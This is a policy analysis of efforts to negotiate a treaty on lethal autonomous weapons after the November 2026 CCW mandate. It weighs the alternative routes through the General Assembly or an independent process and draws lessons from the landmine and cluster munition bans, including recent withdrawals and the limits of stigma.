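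The delegates agreed on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over 2027 and 2028. Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president, said the work should establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate (AFP, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

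Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. This is true of the veto, which both keep, but the United States had asked for five years and an explicitly optional result. It got two years and an instrument that could still become a protocol. That would require the GGE to agree on a text by consensus and a later CCW meeting to agree, also by consensus, to adopt it as binding law. Russia or the United States could block either step without breaking any promise made in November.

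### Three ways round the rule

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, propose contesting the consensus practice inside the CCW. Article 8 does not prescribe consensus, and a vote could not impose a protocol on a state that declined to join it. In practice, however, the mandates of 2023 and 2026 both contain the words "by consensus", so states that called a vote in the GGE would be breaking terms they had just accepted. A Review Conference would first have to adopt rules of procedure that allowed a vote, and the last one adopted no rules. Some supporters of a treaty may also hesitate to abolish a veto that served them in 2011. If Russia, China or the United States left in protest, the CCW would lose the broad membership that had been the main reason for staying there.

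The UN General Assembly offers a second route, because it can start negotiations by vote. In December 2016 it voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to convene a conference on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The conference could also decide by vote, so the nuclear-armed states, none of which took part, could not block the treaty. It was adopted on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one, with one abstention.

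Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have larger majorities than that. The table shows the votes in the General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members vote on disarmament resolutions before voting on them again in plenary.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The vote totals barely changed, but each resolution requested more than the last. The first mainly requested a report from the Secretary-General, and the second arranged informal consultations in New York. The United States voted for both. It voted against the third, which looked ahead to negotiations, and against the resolution of 29 October 2026, which called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against this last one, according to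 Løvold.

A vote for such a resolution commits a state to very little, because Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations and the 2026 text left open whether the instrument would be binding. Løvold counts 130 countries that have signalled support for a new treaty, so at least 33 of the 163 that voted yes had not done so. The resolution also sent the subject back to the CCW, where the five opponents could block it. The nuclear resolution of 2016 won fifty fewer votes but achieved more, because it set up a conference with a mandate and a date. Nobody has yet put an equivalent text on autonomous weapons to a vote, and some of the 163 would probably not support one. For now, the Assembly mostly supplies what Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* calls "moral and political pressure".

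The third route is the independent process that Human Rights Watch proposed in 2022. Its organisers would not need to win a General Assembly vote, and they could require states to accept the goal before taking part, as the hosts did in Brussels and Wellington. But they would not have the Assembly's universal membership or its staff, and they would need a host government.

Løvold reports that days before the November conference opened, Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" inspired by the 1997 and 2008 treaties. On the final day, some civil society groups called for talks outside the CCW, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Løvold wrote the next morning that states serious about the problem would now have to go elsewhere.

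Rauf was more cautious on 24 November, telling Deen that an "Oslo Process" for autonomous weapons depended on whether the CCW's work in 2027 and 2028 produced meaningful results and, if it did not, whether the majority had the political will to move. Wareham set a similar condition in 2016, with the same weakness. As long as the GGE keeps meeting, a hesitant government can say that the CCW has not yet failed, whereas Norway did not wait in 2006.

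The supporters have more potential hosts than they had in 2016. Seven states proposed negotiations in October, and five of them (Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand) had each belonged to the core group of at least one earlier process. But all seven asked for a CCW protocol. On the last evening, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, urged the others to compromise because leaving with no deal "would be terrible for the world". Norway's government had also asked in October for a strong mandate within the CCW.

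## Is a ban worth having if the major military powers stay out?

The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan belong to neither the Mine Ban Treaty nor the Convention on Cluster Munitions. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated in the same way would probably start without most of them, and they include the states best able to build the weapons. The states that joined would give up a capability their rivals kept. This would most disadvantage any member that expected to fight a state outside the treaty, which could use the weapons without breaking any promise. On this view, a partial ban is worse than none because it disarms the states least likely to misuse the weapons.

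Supporters reply that a ban also affects states that never join. Clear prohibitions attach a stigma to using or keeping the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) argues that this stigma can influence non-members and even armed groups. More tangibly, members stop selling the weapon, some forbid their banks to invest in its manufacturers, and they can object when an ally wants to use it in a joint operation.

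### What members have done

The campaigns behind the two treaties publish an annual monitoring report on each. The landmine figures below come from ABC News' summary of the 2026 landmine report, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), except for the stockpile total, which comes from Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The cluster munition figures come from Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), the German edition of the cluster munition report's main findings.

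| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 162 | 112, plus 12 states that have signed but not ratified |
| Stocks destroyed | Over 55 million mines, by 94 countries | 1.49 million munitions holding 179 million submunitions, by 42 countries |
| Recent use by members | Ukraine | None confirmed |
| Recent use by other governments | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |
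| People killed or injured in 2025 | 6,929, including by other unexploded weapons | 1,063 |

Members of the mine ban and cluster munitions treaties have achieved much without the major military powers. When a member destroys its stockpiled mines, nobody can lay them, and Global Rift reports that 32 members have cleared every known minefield on their territory. Members of the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed all their declared stocks.

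Members' good record of avoiding these weapons is weaker evidence, because governments that expected to need them had a reason not to join. The most informative cases are members that later fought a major war. The clearest is Ukraine, which belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty while Russia does not. Ukraine's foreign ministry says Russia's mass use of anti-personnel mines has given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", which is almost exactly the objection to a partial ban.

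Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty during the war, because a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. It instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, which Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) calls unlawful. The 2026 report found that Ukraine had been using the banned mines.

### Did stigma restrain the states outside?

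Bonnie Docherty argued in Just Security in May 2023 that cluster munitions carry a stigma, noting that the United States had not used them since 2003, apart from one attack in Yemen, and that NATO states had refused Ukraine's requests for them. In July 2023 the United States announced its first delivery of cluster munitions to Ukraine. It had made at least seven deliveries by October 2024, according to Particle.news' *New Monitor Report Finds Over 1,200 Civilian Casualties From Cluster Munitions*.

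American restraint on cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines began before the treaties that banned them, so the treaties cannot have started it. American forces last used cluster munitions on a large scale in Iraq in 2003, five years before the Convention on Cluster Munitions. They last used anti-personnel mines extensively in the Gulf War of 1991, and Congress suspended exports of the mines in 1992, five years before the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaties may have prolonged the restraint, and the campaigns that produced them may have helped to start it, but changes in how American forces fought may also have contributed.

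American policy on landmines has moved in both directions since Clinton refused to sign in 1997:

- In 1998 Clinton set a goal of joining the treaty by 2006 if the armed forces could find alternatives to the mines.
- In 2004 George W. Bush dropped that goal.
- In 2014 Barack Obama prohibited the use of anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula.
- In 2020 Donald Trump lifted that restriction.
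- In 2022 Joe Biden restored it.
- In November 2024 Biden decided to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Survivors protested at the treaty's review conference in Cambodia that month, as Human Rights Watch (2025) records.

Obama's landmine policy came close to the Ottawa treaty's main rule even though the United States had not joined, which is some evidence that a norm can influence a non-member. But his successor could cancel the policy without breaking any treaty. The Pentagon also promised in 2008, weeks after the Dublin conference, to stop using its less reliable cluster munitions after 2018, but it abandoned that promise in 2017.

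Pressure on manufacturers also worked for a time. Textron, the last American producer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, saying that the political climate had made export approvals hard to obtain. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped. But Israel has since resumed production under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense, according to the campaigners' press release published by Mines Action Canada (2026). The release lists nine countries with evidence of new production, including China, India, Russia and two NATO members, Poland and Romania.

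In August 2026 the US State Department notified Congress of a plan to move almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine. Handicap International notes that one of the intermediaries would be a company from Bulgaria, which is a member of the cluster munitions treaty. Members may not help anyone transfer the weapons, so the treaty could still obstruct a deal between non-members. No member is known to have made a prohibited transfer since 2010.

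The United States has also hardened its diplomatic position. The General Assembly votes every year on a resolution supporting the cluster munitions treaty. In December 2025, 138 states voted for it, including 25 that had not joined the treaty. Only Russia and the United States voted against it, the United States for the first time.

Recorded cluster munition casualties rose from 314 in 2024 to 1,063 in 2025, including 927 in Ukraine. The comparison is rough because about 40 attacks in 2024 had no published casualty figures. The rise suggests that stigma works best on governments with no pressing need for the weapon. Much of the American restraint dates from years when the United States was not fighting or supplying a war between large armies. Stigma may still have prevented some use, but nobody knows how much more often governments would have used the weapons without the treaties.

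### Britain and the clause on joint operations

Britain is the best example of a ban changing the policy of a well-armed state. It had endorsed the Oslo Declaration but argued that the ban need not cover its own cluster munitions. It went to the Dublin conference in May 2008 hoping to keep two types, an artillery shell that its army had fired in Iraq and a rocket for helicopters. On 28 May, before the conference ended, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up both.

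Britain signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in December 2008 and finished destroying its stock in 2013. The United States, which has not joined, removed the cluster munitions it had stored on British territory, so Britain's membership limited where a state outside the treaty could keep these weapons.

Before Brown made his decision, negotiators had settled a problem that worried many of America's allies. Read strictly, the treaty's rule against helping anyone with a banned activity could have exposed a British officer to prosecution for helping to plan a joint operation in which American forces used cluster munitions. Article 21 therefore allows members to take part in military operations with non-members that might use the weapons. Members still may not use cluster munitions themselves, or expressly request their use when they alone control the choice of weapon. They must also tell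 non-members about their own obligations under the treaty, encourage them to join and make their "best efforts" to discourage use of the weapons.

Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions lets members take part in military operations with non-members that might use the weapons, which campaigners criticized as a loophole. The article made it easier for NATO states to join, but it also reduced the pressure they could put on the United States, because no ally had to refuse to fight alongside American forces. The compromise was probably worth making for a weapon that only some units fire. An autonomous weapons treaty would need a more complicated version, because allied forces share sensor data, communications networks and targeting software. Negotiators would have to decide whether a member that supplies the data for an ally's autonomous attack has assisted in it.

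### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its government had argued that a country facing Russia should not renounce weapons that Russia was using. In a statement from the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), Tamar Gabelnick, director of the Cluster Munition Coalition, warned that the decision had already affected the Mine Ban Treaty and told states to be "extremely wary of a wider domino effect".

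Five states have now left the Mine Ban Treaty, all citing the threat from Russia. According to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025, and Finland and Poland were due to follow early in 2026. Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February. In a statement carried by Counter-IED Report, Finland said it remained committed to the treaty's humanitarian aims but had reassessed its "defence needs in the deteriorated security environment".

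The withdrawals are serious evidence against partial bans. These governments were stable democracies with a good record of keeping treaties. They accepted the rules in peacetime and gave them up when Russia, a neighboring major power that had never accepted them, became more dangerous. Four of the five had never joined the cluster munitions treaty, so that ban already had few members along Russia's border.

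The damage is limited, though, because all the withdrawals from both treaties come from one group of neighbouring countries with the same adversary, Russia. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in both treaties. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have recently joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and Vanuatu has joined the cluster munitions treaty. The three small island states do not make up for the loss of Finland and Poland. Lebanon matters more, because it has a long history of mine contamination and borders Israel, which has not joined the treaty.

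### How far the precedents carry over

The most dependable benefits of the two treaties came from destroying stocks, clearing land and helping survivors. An autonomous weapons treaty could include help for victims, but autonomous weapons do not leave minefields behind, and there may be no separate stock to destroy if the same drone can fly with or without an operator. Most of the benefit would have to come from restraint in use, where the earlier treaties have had the least influence on states outside them.

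In 2020, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against landmines and blinding lasers, and concluded that the newer campaign was relying on arguments and treaty designs that had suited different weapons. The earlier campaigners had simple messages, that mines maim civilians and that blinding people is cruel. Each weapon was a recognizable object that caused a characteristic injury.

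Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that an operator may use for one task and not the next. An autonomous drone can look the same as a remotely piloted one, and autonomy produces no distinctive wound. Rosert and Sauer argued that this makes autonomous weapons harder to stigmatize, because people need a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons.

They also thought the campaign's main legal argument, that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, might no longer hold if the machines improve. They recommended arguing instead that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They wanted a treaty that required human control over the use of force rather than one that banned a category of weapons.

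They doubted that a ban had enough support, because they counted only 30 states in favour and theories of how norms spread suggest that about a third of all states is needed. But by November 2026, some 130 countries had signalled support for a new treaty. They also identified the lack of an influential government willing to lead, and there is still no such government.

Human Rights Watch's 2020 report gives the best answer to the claim that autonomy cannot be banned because it is a function. The Mine Ban Treaty already draws its line at human control, prohibiting mines that their victims set off but not mines that a soldier watches and detonates remotely. The Chemical Weapons Convention draws its line at purpose, prohibiting toxic chemicals as weapons while leaving industry free to use them. Human Rights Watch also cites the protocol on blinding lasers, which did not interfere with laser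 surgery, but concedes that blinding lasers are a narrower class.

This answers the problem of definition better than that of verification. An inspector can examine a mine's fuse, but checking whether a drone needs an operator's approval before it attacks would require examining its software, which the owner could change afterwards. The Mine Ban Treaty also relied mainly on self-reporting, but other states could watch a government destroy its mines, and a government that changed its mind had to buy or build new ones. A state that had only disabled an autonomous mode might restore it with a software update.

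The two sides were close on the form of a treaty. The proposal in the Human Rights Watch report begins with a general duty to maintain meaningful human control, much as Rosert and Sauer wanted. It would also ban weapons that by their nature operate without such control, and systems that use data such as weight or heat to select people as targets. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, subject to rules that kept them under human control. Member states would therefore give up less than the phrase "a ban on killer robots" implies, and could probably keep defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles.

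Charli Carpenter argued in World Politics Review that the earlier bans had "dramatically altered" the behaviour of states that never signed. That claim was easier to defend when she made it, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. She also said that, unlike the campaign against autonomous weapons, earlier bans on weapons not yet in use owed much of their impetus to Russia or the Soviet Union, a difference that helps the sceptics. This is doubtful for blinding lasers, which Sweden and Switzerland put on the agenda, but the United States did change sides before states adopted the protocol banning them, and no major power has done so on autonomous weapons.

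### Does battlefield use change the comparison?

Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote in 2026 that the use of autonomous weapons in the war between Russia and Ukraine was causing casualties every day. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, he called them "a battlefield reality". Governments can no longer say, as at least sixteen did in 2016, that there is nothing yet to regulate.

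Campaigners can now cite casualties, but they still lack the kind of evidence that landmine campaigners had. Doctors in field hospitals could count mine injuries and photograph the patients. An investigator who finds a destroyed vehicle and the remains of a drone may be unable to tell whether a person or a program chose the target, which was also unclear after the Harop strike in 2016. Soldiers killed in combat may also attract less public sympathy than farmers and children injured years after a war, although the argument from human dignity applies to them too.

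The war has also shown why armies want these weapons. Blanchard lists reach, speed, low cost and relief from shortages of front-line troops. Autonomous weapons can also, in theory, keep working when the link to the operator fails. A treaty requiring human control would put its members at the greatest disadvantage then, because an operator who has lost contact with a drone cannot approve or stop its attack. Landmine campaigners had an easier task because they could cite studies suggesting that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars.

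Blanchard argues that states should stop treating a binding treaty as the only result worth having. He says political declarations and guidance on existing law can also influence behaviour and prepare the way for binding rules later. This approach might bring in some of the major powers, since the United States has long preferred voluntary measures. But the American landmine restrictions of 2014 were also voluntary, and they lasted less than six years.
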